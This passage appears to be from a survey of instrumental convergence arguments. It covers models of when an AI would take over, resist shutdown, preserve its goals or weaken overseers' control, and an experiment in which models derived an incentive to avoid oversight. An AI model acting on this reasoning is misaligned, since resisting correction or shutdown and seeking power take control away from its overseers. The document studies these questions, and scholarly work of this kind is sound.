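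An AI with few routes to power might also be able to gain power only by doing something it objects to. Carlsmith thinks that if developers could control an AI's aversions well enough, they might block most routes by making it unwilling to lie, manipulate people, hack anything or do anything its overseers would disapprove of at the time. Whether they can control its aversions that well is a separate question.

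*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) reports an informal argument by Leonard Dung that restores the classic assumption. Dung argues that disempowering humanity would bring an AI very large benefits, and that a sufficiently superior AI should find it easy and so would sacrifice little by doing it. The paper says the argument from convergence to takeover deserves at least to be taken seriously, but ultimately needs extensive empirical evidence. As with the similar reply to Gallow's billionaire example, making an act easy doesn't overcome an AI's aversion to the act itself.

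Saklakov's mathematical model shows how much the assumption contributes. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, imagines an AI that earns a reward r at every step until people shut it down, which they do with probability s per step. The AI can instead take over at once. This costs it C and the first step's reward, but it always succeeds, and nobody can shut the AI down afterwards. With a discount rate γ, the values of the two policies are:

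- cooperate: r / (1 − γ(1 − s))
- take over: γr / (1 − γ) − C

If γ is 0.99 and s is 1%, cooperating is worth about 50r and taking over is worth 99r − C, so the AI should take over if C is less than about 49r. If γ is 0.9, cooperating is worth about 9.2r and taking over at most 9r, so the AI should cooperate even if C is zero. This illustrates Carlsmith's time horizon condition, since an AI with a γ of 0.9 cares too little about the future to give up one step's reward for it.

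Saklakov concludes that a capable and far-sighted AI will choose confrontation unless people align it well or constrain it. But this assumes that every attempt succeeds. If failure meant immediate shutdown, an AI with γ = 0.99 would need a chance of success above about 51% for an attempt to be worthwhile, even with C = 0. Saklakov models an aligned AI as having an enormous C, so the result that aligned systems don't fight follows almost directly from the definition.

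The model adds to Carlsmith's account of the cooperative alternative by making its value depend on how likely people are to shut the AI down. If that risk falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, cooperating is worth about 91r, and the AI could gain at most 8r by taking over. Threatening an AI with shutdown may therefore give it a stronger reason to resist.

Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence could take over easily if AI progress were very fast, but he doesn't think this is obvious. People could use the somewhat weaker AI systems that already existed to improve computer security and monitor the new system. Rival developers would also have powerful systems of their own. This could prevent any single AI from taking over, but it would leave people relying on the other AIs to stay on their side. He thinks this dependence will be much harder to avoid.

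### An incentive of unknown size

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) defends a version of the convergence thesis. Clark considers an AI whose goal takes time to achieve and which people can override at any moment. If the AI thinks it has nothing to gain from their corrections, the possibility of an override lowers how much of its goal it can expect to achieve, whatever the goal is. It therefore has a reason to prefer a world in which people are less likely to intervene. But Clark grants Gallow's point that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction".

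To turn the incentive into a prediction, one has to compare the AI's possible responses. It might comply, make itself indispensable, influence its overseers or try to remove them. For any response other than compliance, Clark calculates the net gain roughly as follows, with the letter k standing for one of the paper's probabilities:

gain = q × Δ − c − k × (d′ − d)

Here d is the loss the AI already expects from a possible override, Δ is the part of that loss it would recover if the response worked, and q is the chance that it works. The term c is the loss from making the response, k is the probability that the response provokes an override that would not otherwise have happened, and d′ is the loss from that override.

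Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI has a 5% chance of being overridden and would lose 80 points if it were. Its expected loss d is 4 points, which is the most it could recover. The AI would give up 1 point to run a campaign to influence its overseers, with an even chance of recovering 3. If there is a 10% chance that the campaign provokes an override, the AI expects to lose about 7 points by running it. If that chance is only 0.5%, it expects to gain about 0.1. The incentive to reduce human control exists in both cases, but acting on it yields an expected gain only in the second. Clark calls the incentive a "regret" when no available action would yield an expected gain.

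Removing all of humanity would also deprive the AI of the people who supply its electricity, hardware and maintenance. If these are worth 10 points to the AI in the example, a method of removing everyone that was certain to work and used no resources would recover 4 points but lose 10. This would not give the AI a reason to spare the few people who hold the off switch, however, since they supply little of what it needs. Clark also expects the protection to weaken as AI systems learn to do without human help.

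In the paper, Clark tests whether AI models can work out this incentive for themselves. Eight leading models, each from a different developer, were given an abstract description of an agent with a fixed goal, a need to keep operating and human overseers whose interventions it regarded as worthless. In the main run, 60 of 79 answers stated that the agent had a reason to make intervention less likely or less damaging. Six of the eight models derived the whole argument in most of their answers. In an earlier pilot, three models had stopped before the last step because the description put the override outside the agent's control. They had reasonably noticed that the agent could not act on the incentive.

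The experiment is some evidence that current models can recognise that avoiding human control is useful, which is part of what Carlsmith's agency conditions require. The evidence is weak because a single AI model scored the answers and the description supplied all the premises. As Clark acknowledges, the experiment also doesn't show that a model would think of a plan to avoid human control while doing another task, or would want to carry it out.

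### Whether the list is complete

Some AI systems could seek power without meeting all of Carlsmith's conditions. As in his 2021 report, he sets aside systems that want power for its own sake. He also leaves out systems that seek power irrationally, when their own goals give them more reason not to, because the convergence argument is about systems for which seeking power makes sense.

An AI that met all the conditions would almost by definition try to gain power, because it would notice the option, judge it best overall and carry it out. The incentive condition is broad enough to cover nearly any further consideration, but people using the five factors may still overlook some. Carlsmith gives the example of a person who doesn't want to be greedy. She objects to choosing one option over another in her circumstances, which isn't clearly an objection to either the means or the result.

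Clark also considers the AI's opinion of its overseers. An AI might be certain of its goal but know that it makes mistakes. If it expects engineers to catch most of them, their ability to intervene could help it achieve its goal, and it would have a reason to keep them in charge. In Carlsmith's terms, this makes cooperation more valuable. Saklakov's model treats every shutdown as a pure loss, so it leaves out this benefit.

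Timing also complicates the comparison. An AI with a 5% chance of success today might expect a 90% chance next year. It could cooperate until then, so its good behaviour now would not show that it lacked the motive. Clark notes that a calculation covering a single decision also leaves out the strategy of weakening people's ability to detect and punish an attempt before making it.

The pursuit claim needs one more premise, about how common these conditions are. Carlsmith's list describes when a single AI would seek power, but the pursuit claim is about a wide range of agents. In the simple model, the assumption that u is spread evenly supplied this premise. For real systems, how common the conditions are depends on how developers train the systems and what opportunities they meet. Carlsmith warns against assuming that an AI will take any chance of power it gets. Ordinary training might leave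 a system uninterested in a 1% chance of taking over the world by lying, stealing and murdering, even if success would serve one of its goals.

If a takeover required several AI systems to work together, each would also have to expect a large enough share of the proceeds, and they would need a reason to ally against people rather than with them. Carlsmith compares this to asking why a large group of people doesn't steal everything that a man called Bob owns. The law and their consciences are part of the reason, but so are the difficulty of organising, the small share each would get and the lack of any reason to target Bob in particular. If the systems acted separately, anyone predicting a takeover would have to explain why enough of them acted before people could respond to the first. Carlsmith suggests that a war might give many systems an opportunity at once, or that one system's open rebellion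 might persuade others to join.

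## Whether the usefulness claim has real content, 2025

Most critics of the pursuit claim accept that power would help with most goals. But if "power" means the ability to get what one wants, that claim is true by definition and, as Gallow had objected, uninteresting. The definition is also little help to an observer who doesn't know what an agent wants, since a quiet room, for example, gives power to someone who wants to sleep but not to someone who wants to win an election.

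Tarsney responds with definitions of power that don't mention the agent's goals. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of results, whether or not it wants any of them. Under these definitions, the claim that agents with most goals would choose power requires a proof. He also wanted a more general result than the earlier theorems, which assume that an agent adds up rewards over time or lives in a universe divided into regions.

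### Lotteries and random agents

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, a diagram of branching paths. At some branching points the agent chooses the branch, and at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice it might reach, which can include choosing at random.

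Each strategy gives every outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls the resulting list of probabilities a lottery. Suppose a robot controls a lamp that will end up red, green or blue. If a strategy makes red 60% likely and green and blue 20% likely each, its lottery is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). With three outcomes, the possible lotteries form a triangle, and at each corner one colour is certain.

L(t) is the set of lotteries the agent could obtain from position t in the tree. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses between two positions by comparing the best lottery it could get from each.

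Tarsney's random agent has a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome. He places three conditions on the probability distribution that generates these utilities:

- **Symmetry.** Swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely set of goals, so no outcome has an advantage in advance.
- **Regularity.** Every region of possible utilities has some chance, so an observer cannot rule any out beforehand.
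- **Non-uniformity.** The agent has zero probability of liking all outcomes equally, since it would then have no goals.

Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't assume that the agent's utilities for different outcomes are independent. An agent that likes red may be more likely to like green and blue. But symmetry still conflicts with the idea that an agent will value similar outcomes similarly. If the outcomes included two shades of red, the agent would be no more likely to value them similarly than to value red and blue similarly. Readers who objected to Gallow's random draw on this ground could object to Tarsney's too.

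Power is weakly convergent if a random agent's chance of choosing the more powerful of two positions is at least 1/2, strictly convergent if the chance is greater than 1/2, and absolutely convergent if it is 1. Each requirement must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. If both positions are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

### Sets that contain other sets

The simplest way for position t to give more power than position s is inclusion, L(s) ⊂ L(t), which means the agent could get every lottery from t that it could get from s, and at least one more. Suppose the robot can enter a small room, where it can make the lamp red or green, or a large room, where it can make the lamp red, green or blue. If it never likes two colours equally, it has a one-in-three chance of liking blue best, and it then chooses the large room. Otherwise the rooms are equally good,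 and it tosses a coin. Its chance of choosing the large room is therefore 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

To prove that inclusion always gives strict convergence, Tarsney has to show that some agents would gain from the extra lotteries. Because an agent can toss a coin between strategies, it can also get any mixture of two available lotteries, so L(s) has no gaps or dents. A standard theorem in geometry then implies that, for any lottery outside L(s), some utility function ranks it above everything in L(s). Slightly different utility functions give the same ranking, and regularity ensures that this group of functions has some probability. So some random agents strictly prefer t, none strictly prefers s, and the rest divide evenly. The indifferent agents prevent the result from being absolute.

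Interiority is a stricter condition. It requires L(s) to lie inside L(t) without touching its edge, so that t extends the agent's possibilities in every direction. Suppose one set of lamp controls gives the robot its chosen colour 60% of the time and each other colour 20% of the time, while a better set gives it the chosen colour 80% of the time and each other colour 10%. Let a, b and c be the robot's utilities for its favourite, second and least favourite colours. The gain from having the better controls is:

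(0.8a + 0.1b + 0.1c) − (0.6a + 0.2b + 0.2c) = 0.1(a − b) + 0.1(a − c)

This is zero only if the robot likes all three colours equally, so every robot with any preference among them chooses the better controls. The general proof works the same way. L(t) contains a lottery that improves on the agent's best lottery in L(s) by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so interiority gives absolute convergence.

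Tarsney concedes that real agents will rarely, if ever, face options that either condition ranks, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. He defends the results as useful idealisations, like theorems about infinitely repeated games.

How often the conditions apply also depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes record the agent's own choices, as they do in Gallow's model, then a red lamp in the small room and a red lamp in the large room are different outcomes, so neither room's set of lotteries contains the other's. The same is true if having more options brings extra work or resentment, because the robot can't then get the small room's results in the large room. In both cases the theorems are still true, but they don't apply to the choice between the rooms.

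### Relabelling the outcomes

One position can seem to give more power than another even when the two offer different outcomes. Suppose the small room allows only red and the large room allows green or blue, so neither set of options contains the other. If red and green swap labels, the small room's only lottery becomes one of those available in the large room. Tarsney therefore considers a third condition, permuted inclusion, under which t gives more power than s if, after some relabelling of the outcomes, L(t) contains everything in L(s) and more. Turner and colleagues used a similar idea when they compared states by looking for relabelled copies of paths.

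With one colour against two, the large room contains the robot's favourite two times in three. But permuted inclusion guarantees only weak convergence. Tarsney proves this with a choice like the following, where the numbers are the probabilities of red, green and blue:

- Room 1: (1/2, 1/3, 1/6)
- Room 2: (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) or (1/6, 2/3, 1/6)

Room 2 offers Room 1's lottery with red and green swapped, plus a second lottery, so it gives more power. But blue has a probability of 1/6 in every lottery, so it can't affect the choice. A robot enters Room 1 if it prefers red to green, and Room 2 if it prefers green to red. By symmetry, these preferences are equally likely. The second lottery makes Room 2 better for robots that would have chosen it anyway, but doesn't attract any others.

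The fourth condition, permuted interiority, restores strict convergence by requiring the relabelled set to fit inside the larger one without touching its edge. By symmetry, a random agent is as likely to prefer the original set L(s) to its relabelled copy as the reverse. Because L(t) extends beyond the copy in every direction, every agent with a preference finds t better than the copy. Agents that only slightly prefer the original set to the copy therefore choose t too, which makes t the more likely choice. An agent may still choose s if it strongly prefers outcomes that it can get only from s.

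| Condition | When t gives more power than s | Guaranteed grade of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | L(t) contains all of L(s), and more | Strict |
| Interiority | L(s) lies inside L(t) without touching its edge | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | L(t) contains all of a relabelled L(s), and more | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled L(s) lies inside L(t) without touching its edge | Strict |

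### What an agent would risk for power

Tarsney admits that the proofs for inclusion and interiority are elementary, but he thinks the results are worth having. One reason is that they have implications for choices in which gaining power involves some sacrifice or risk. An agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position should accept at least a small one to reach it.

Suppose the agent can stay at s or try to reach t. The attempt has a probability p of ending in a bad outcome with utility d. It should try if:

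(1 − p) × EU(t) + p × d > EU(s)

where EU(t) and EU(s) are the expected utilities of the best lotteries at t and s. Under interiority, EU(t) is always greater than EU(s), so every agent with a preference among the outcomes will make the attempt if p is small enough. Under inclusion, some agents will and others won't, but no agent would take any risk to move from t to s.

The lamp controls show how large such a risk could be. Suppose the robot can replace the 60% controls with the 80% ones, but the attempt might leave the lamp stuck on the robot's least favourite colour. The robot's utility is 1 for its favourite colour and 0 for its least favourite. If it values the middle colour at 0, its present controls are worth 0.6 and the better ones 0.8, so it should accept any risk below 25%. If it likes the middle colour as much as its favourite, the controls are worth 0.8 and 0.9, and the limit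 drops to about 11%. For robots that value the middle colour between 0 and 1, the limit is between these two figures.

This goes beyond the tautology. An observer who knows nothing about the robot's taste in colours can predict that it will accept a 5% risk and refuse a 30% risk. The prediction could be false of a real robot, which might not maximise expected utility or might dislike changing its controls. Tarsney also thinks the results are significant because they lend some support to claims about particular subgoals, such as survival, information and resources.

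The results don't imply that agents will want power for harmful purposes. Thorstad notes that an agent could seek power in Turner and colleagues' sense to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. The same point applies to Tarsney's definitions, under which a robot with better lamp controls has more power even though it isn't a threat to anyone.

### Why no complete ranking of power works

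All four conditions leave many pairs of positions unranked. A numerical measure would rank every pair, and Tarsney considers one that averages, over every possible event (any set of outcomes), the highest probability the agent could give that event. But he proves that no complete ranking, including this one, can be both weakly convergent and strictly convergent wherever it ranks one position above another.

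A case with four outcomes is enough to show why. The agent can choose one of two options:

- **Option A:** remove one outcome of its choice, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/3.
- **Option B:** raise one outcome of its choice to a probability of 1/2, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/6.

An agent that is easy to please gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the rest a utility of 1. Option A lets it remove the bad outcome, so it is certain to be satisfied. Option B lets it make one of the good outcomes more likely, but the bad one still has a probability of 1/6. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest a utility of 0. Option A can raise the probability of its favourite outcome only to 1/3, while option B can raise it to 1/2.

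| Agent | Utilities | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 5/6 | A |
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | B |

Suppose that 99% of random agents are easy to please, that each outcome is equally likely to be the bad one, and that the other 1% have utilities spread evenly over every possibility. This distribution meets all three of Tarsney's conditions, and at least 99% of agents choose A. If 99% are instead hard to please, at least 99% choose B. No single ranking of A and B is right about both distributions. Ranking A higher is wrong about the second, ranking B higher is wrong about the first, and ranking them equal is wrong about both because it would require agents to be equally likely to choose either.

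The averaging measure happens to give A and B exactly the same score. B can give a higher probability to any single outcome (1/2 against 1/3), and A to any set of three outcomes (1 against 5/6). These differences cancel out, and the options do equally well on pairs. If utilities were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, a random agent would be equally likely to choose A or B. But complete ignorance about an agent's goals is no reason to use that distribution.

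The two options offer different kinds of power. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly ideal wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes nearly worthless wants a better chance of the few it likes. Tarsney concludes that any definition of power that doesn't account for how agents get their goals will either leave some positions unranked or fail to predict which positions agents tend to choose.

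### Near-absolute power

The problem largely disappears when one option gives an agent nearly complete control. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. An agent with absolute power can obtain every possible lottery, so no other option would be better for it, whatever its preferences. In the four-outcome example, absolute power is worth 1 to both kinds of agent. That is twice the value of option B to the hard-to-please agent, but the easy-to-please agent gains nothing over option A.

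Complete certainty is unrealistic, and Tarsney says that absolute power may be impossible if the outcomes are detailed enough. But small changes to the available lotteries change their expected utility only slightly, so near-absolute power should be almost as attractive as absolute power.

Suppose a third option, C, lets the agent bring about any one of the four outcomes with 97% probability, leaving 1% for each of the others. C is worth 0.99 to the easy-to-please agent and 0.97 to the hard-to-please one. Every agent with a preference chooses C over B, because C satisfies the interiority condition. C doesn't contain A, since it can't rule out any outcome entirely, and the easy-to-please agent still chooses A. But if utilities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about 1 in 2,000 random agents would choose A over C, whereas the odds between A and B were even under the same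 assumption.

Agents may also take large risks for this much power. Suppose an agent already has option B and can try for C, but a failed attempt leads to an outcome with utility 0. The easy-to-please agent should try if its chance of failing is below about 16%, and the hard-to-please agent should try if its chance is below about 48%.

Tarsney therefore expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless the attempt has very serious drawbacks or they can already expect to do very well without it. This supports the focus on a single superintelligence with no serious rivals in early arguments about AI risk. But future AI agents might live in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people have nothing like absolute power, and where pursuing power is risky and may mean giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. In that case, he thinks,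 knowing that power is a convergent instrumental goal may help relatively little in predicting how AI agents will behave.

### A direction but rarely a size

Even when one option gives more power than another, strict convergence implies only that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the one that gives more power. Suppose the lamp can be any of 100 colours, the robot likes no two equally, and the large room offers all of them. If the small room offers 99, the robot has a 50.5% chance of choosing the large room. If the small room offers only one, the chance is 99.5%. Power is strictly convergent in both cases, but its usefulness predicts behaviour well only in the second.

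These figures also assume that the agent chooses between two rooms and loses nothing by entering either. Tarsney thinks the most interesting calculation would be how often an agent seeks power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off. He leaves this to future work because it requires a well-supported assumption about how the agent's goals are distributed. In the simple takeover model, changing that assumption alone raised the share of agents that attempted takeover from 5% to 50%.

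Tarsney remarks that the exact probabilities are in a sense beside the point, because a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power "would be more than enough to worry about!" Even odds would justify worry, but his theorems don't give even odds for a real system. They are about agents with random goals, and he says he has given no argument that the goals of actual AI systems will be random "or anything close". For all he has shown, these systems might predictably have values that make them uninterested in seeking power, or values close enough to human ones that their having power would do no harm.

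Knowing something about an agent's goals can reverse the prediction. Suppose the small room offers only red and the large room offers all 100 colours. A random robot has a 99.5% chance of choosing the large room. But a robot built to make the lamp red gains nothing from the other 99 colours, so it will choose the small room if the large one is any harder to enter. Thorstad's objection to counting shuffled values therefore applies to random agents too.

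The usefulness claim can still affect a probability estimate. Suppose someone estimates that a new system has a 2% chance of trying to gain power, and then realises that power would help with most of the goals it might have. She should probably raise her estimate, but she can't work out from the usefulness claim alone whether to raise it to 3% or 30%. The right figure depends on what the system could gain, what it would risk and what goals it acquired in training.

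## Why some subgoals are more widely shared than others, 2025

The usefulness claim is easier to defend for some means than for others. An agent that wants a stick of gum within the next minute has to survive for that minute, but it has little use for a faster processor or the resources of another planet. Bostrom argued for each of his five convergent subgoals separately and gave each its own caveats. He considered goal preservation in a sense the most fundamental of the five, and it has since become the most disputed.

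### Self-preservation

Bostrom's argument for self-preservation applies to agents whose goals extend into the future. Such an agent can often make success more likely if it is still around to act later, so it has a reason now to survive. He concludes only that agents with no final interest in survival would care about it to some degree under a fairly wide range of conditions.

How much an agent would value its own survival depends on what would happen without it. Suppose a robot has a 98% chance of delivering some coffee if it survives, and nobody else will bring it. Its survival raises the chance of delivery by 98 percentage points. If a second robot would take over and succeed 95% of the time, the first robot's survival adds only 3 points, and a mild dislike of disobeying people could outweigh that gain. Bostrom expects this situation to be common among software agents, which can copy themselves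 or move to another machine, so any particular copy may not matter much.

Tarsney derives the value of survival from his results about power. A destroyed agent can't influence anything, so its only lottery is the one the world would produce without it. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, it has every option that a destroyed agent has, and usually more. This is Tarsney's inclusion condition, which guarantees that a random agent is more likely than not to choose survival.

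Suppose the lamp in his example will certainly be red if the robot is destroyed, while a surviving robot can make it red, green or blue. If the robot never likes two colours equally, there is a two-in-three chance that its favourite is green or blue, in which case it chooses to survive. If its favourite is red, it is indifferent and tosses a coin. Its chance of choosing survival is 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. If the three colours would instead be equally likely without the robot, it gains by surviving whichever colour it prefers, and the chance rises to 1.

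Treating an idle agent as having the same effects as a destroyed one is an idealisation. A deposed dictator who does nothing still affects his country, because his rivals fear his return. People might likewise spend years guarding against an AI that never acts. And an agent that wants to be switched off cannot achieve that by doing nothing.

### From self-preservation to avoiding shutdown

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines how people use this subgoal to argue that dangerous AI systems would be hard to switch off. He sets out the argument in three steps:

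1. For a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent would be more likely to achieve its goal if it preserved itself.
2. Agents with those goals are therefore likely to pursue self-preservation in those situations.
3. They are therefore likely to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad first objects that the argument considers one goal at a time, whereas an agent may have many. A household robot might assign a value of 1 to delivering a coffee and 3 to respecting its owner's wishes. Resisting shutdown would serve the first goal and defeat the second, so the robot should let its owner switch it off. To reach the second step, defenders need to show that self-preservation serves most *sets* of goals and explain how agents weigh conflicting goals.

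Having several goals doesn't always weaken an agent's reason to survive. A robot that wants to deliver coffee, water the plants and look after its owner has three reasons to keep running. The argument for survival fails only when one of the agent's goals gives it a strong enough reason not to resist shutdown, as respect for the owner's wishes does in the example.

Thorstad also finds the conclusion too weak for its purpose. The argument is meant to answer people who say we could simply switch off an AI that was about to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. It must therefore show that agents would avoid shutdown even when they are about to cause such a catastrophe. But a catastrophe would frustrate many final goals. For example, a robot that wants to serve customers could not do so if humans were extinct. Defenders could assume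 that an agent places no final value on human welfare or on what people want, or that its other goals often outweigh these, but Thorstad points out that neither assumption follows from Bostrom's thesis.

Thorstad also discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, stop people from pressing it or press it itself. Given six assumptions, the agent reliably stops people from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and presses it if it prefers the opposite. This applies to many goals, since most agents would have a preference one way or the other. But one assumption is that the agent cares only about results, which excludes a process-based preference against interfering with the button. Thorstad compares such a preference to his dog's behaviour on walks. The dog would rather eat what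 he has found than leave it, but he drops it when asked.

### Goal preservation and its four exceptions

An agent that still wants paperclips next year will make more of them than one that has come to want cakes. Bostrom infers that agents have a present reason to prevent changes to their final goals. The argument doesn't cover instrumental goals, which a sensible agent revises whenever it learns. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020) describes a stronger version, in which an agent that cares only about maximising its utility function will never choose an action that it can predict would alter that function.

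Bostrom considers goal preservation more fundamental than survival for software agents. If an AI has a thousand copies, deleting one hardly affects the chance of achieving its goal, but retraining them all to pursue a different goal could leave nothing working towards the original. Survival seems more basic to people because they usually want it for its own sake.

Yet he lists four factors that could lead an agent to change its final goals deliberately:

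- **Social signalling.** An agent may lose good deals because its partners don't trust it to keep its side. It could make keeping its promises a final goal and let them verify the change.
- **Other agents' preferences.** Others may care what goals an agent has, and it may have a reason to satisfy them, as Omohundro's defeated military system does, or to frustrate them.
- **Preferences about its own goals.** An agent may want to become compassionate, for example.
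- **Storage costs.** Part of a utility function may take up more memory or processing than it is worth. If keeping a clause costs 1 unit, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that the clause will ever save the agent 1,000 units, the agent should delete it.

He also discusses people who decide to have a child. They may foresee that they will come to love the child for its own sake, although they don't yet and may not even like children in general. Some might already want to become that kind of person. Others might want a role in life that happens to bring about the change.

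The first two exceptions depend on other agents, so they would matter a great deal to an AI that had to trade with people and rival systems, but hardly at all to one that already controlled the world. Even when one of the four exceptions applies, the agent changes a goal because doing so serves its current goals, not merely because it won't care about the old goal afterward.

### The timing problem

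In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (July 2025), Southan, Ward and Semler challenge the basic argument. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality. They argue that an agent that drops a goal does not violate means-rationality, because it never fails to take a required means to a goal it has.

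One of their examples is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever somebody presents it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. She did nothing wrong on Tuesday, because by then she no longer had the goal, and she didn't turn down any cake on Monday.

The natural reply is that Ronya erred on Monday by setting herself up to miss Tuesday's cake. Southan et al. call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to throw away a means one will need, for example, to sell one's brushes the day before painting a wall. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent no longer has the goal when the failure occurs.

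In a LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan clarified that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it is usually rational. He denies only that dropping it is *irrational*. He therefore accepts that preserving goals is useful, but rejects the usual reason for expecting rational agents to do it. He added that the paper's argument is not a prediction that AI systems will change their goals.

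One commenter replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button to preserve it. According to the commenter, Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she presses the button. Means-rationality requires her to take the necessary means to her goal, and preserving the goal is one of them, whether or not she later counts the unpainted wall as a failure.

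This reply succeeds if what Marian wants is a blue wall. It fails if she wants only to avoid falling short of whatever she happens to be aiming at. Several commenters made a similar distinction between ways of judging the future. Let V₀ be an agent's values now, Vₜ its values at a later time t, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. The agent could maximise either of these:

- by its present values: E[V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + …]
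- by the values it will have at each time: E[V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + …]

An agent of the second kind has a reason to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve. One commenter thought Southan must have this kind of agent in mind, or else one that ignores the future altogether. He answered that he was assuming neither. Ronya can foresee Tuesday perfectly well and simply regard the missed cake as irrelevant, since she won't want it then. The three possibilities lead Marian to different choices:

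| How Marian judges the future | If she keeps the goal | If she drops it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By her present values | The wall is blue | The wall is unfinished | Keep it |
| By her values at each time | She has another day's work to do | She could be satisfied with any wall | Switch to an easier goal |
| By whether she neglects a goal she still has | No failure | No failure | Either |

Other commenters thought that the timing problem affected only extremely short-sighted agents, because an agent that plans even two steps ahead can see that a new goal might lead it to take a bad second step. They allowed an exception where the new goal would lead to the same step. For example, an AI that wants to make paperclips without killing anybody could drop the condition about killing at no loss, provided that killing people would never yield more paperclips. Southan replied that the real disagreement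 was about what it means to have a goal, not about short-sightedness. Another commenter, Seth Herd, argued that if an agent doesn't care whether its goal is achieved, it doesn't have a goal in the ordinary sense. Southan said he was writing another paper on that question.

The timing problem also conflicts with Gallow's finding that agents with random desires are biased towards keeping them. Gallow's agent ranks possible worlds by how much it likes them now, as in the first row of the table. Southan and his co-authors say rationality does not require judging the future this way. Tarsney's model doesn't resolve the dispute, because it assumes agents are certain that their utilities will never change. If an AI maximises expected utility as most decision theorists understand it, Gallow's result applies and the AI will usually have reason to protect its goals. Whether a trained system judges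 the future this way is an empirical question that neither side's analysis of rationality has answered.

Southan finds it plausible that AI systems will judge the future by their present values, since people roughly do and some current systems seem to. But he regards this as a separate, narrower argument, because defenders of the convergence thesis want it to cover a superintelligence unlike any mind we know. The narrower argument is enough for someone worried about the systems companies are likely to build. An AI could also be dangerous without preserving its goals. A commenter pointed out that the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks treats drifting goals as a danger in themselves.

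### Cognitive enhancement and information

Better reasoning and more knowledge usually lead to better decisions, so Bostrom expects many kinds of agent to want them. The standard measure of a piece of information's value is the expected value of the agent's best decision with the information, minus the expected value of its best decision without it.

Suppose a delivery robot has to choose between two roads, one of which is blocked. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the left road is the clear one. A successful delivery is worth 1, so going left is worth 0.6. A traffic report that was always right would raise this to 1, so the report is worth 0.4. But a report that was right only 55% of the time would be worthless. Even if it said the right road was clear, the robot would still put the chance that the left one was clear at about 55%, so it would go left anyway.

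In this calculation, free information can at worst leave the decision unchanged. This is Good's theorem, which the statistician I. J. Good published in the 1960s. Tarsney obtains a similar result from his inclusion condition. An agent that learns something can still choose whatever it would have chosen in ignorance, so learning never removes a lottery from its options and may add some. He treats cognitive self-improvement the same way, as a means of extracting more information from the evidence an agent already has.

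The result assumes that getting information takes no time or resources, which is almost never true. If the traffic report took so long to arrive that the delivery lost half its value, the robot should set off without it. Bostrom notes that the result also assumes that the agent has no wish to be ignorant of anything and that other agents cannot see what it knows. For example, a bank clerk who doesn't know the combination of the safe may be in less danger, because the clerk is less useful to robbers.

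Gallow thought enhancement leaves more to chance, partly because an agent can't foresee all the ways its cleverer self might choose differently. His result doesn't contradict Tarsney's, because Gallow's worlds include the agent's own acts, so an enhanced agent can't get all its old options back.

An agent with good advisers may need little intelligence of its own. Bostrom also gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its brain. By contrast, he thinks an agent with fairly unbounded goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence would value greater intelligence very highly, because it might enable the agent to shape the whole future.

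### Technology

Bostrom uses "better technology" to mean, at its simplest, more efficient ways of turning inputs into things an agent values. The agent has to weigh the improvement against the effort of developing the technology, learning to use it and fitting it in with what the agent already has.

Suppose an AI makes 100 paperclips a day. A new machine would make 120, but production would stop for five days during installation. After T days the old machine will have made 100T paperclips and the new one 120(T − 5), so switching yields more paperclips only if production continues for more than 30 days. An AI with an order due in three weeks should keep the old machine.

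Whether a technology is better also depends on the agent's goals. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but Bostrom thinks handloom weavers may have had good reasons to oppose them, since the looms would make their skills obsolete. He concludes that technology is a widely convergent subgoal only if one judges each technology in its social setting and by a particular agent's goals.

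He expects a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals, to develop manufacturing and space travel to a very high standard. But he says it might leave a technology undeveloped if it had no use for it, thought it would take too many resources, objected to the technology itself, or had committed not to develop it. A singleton that feared breaking up, as a world government might, could also avoid inventing weapons that rebels would use.

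### Resources

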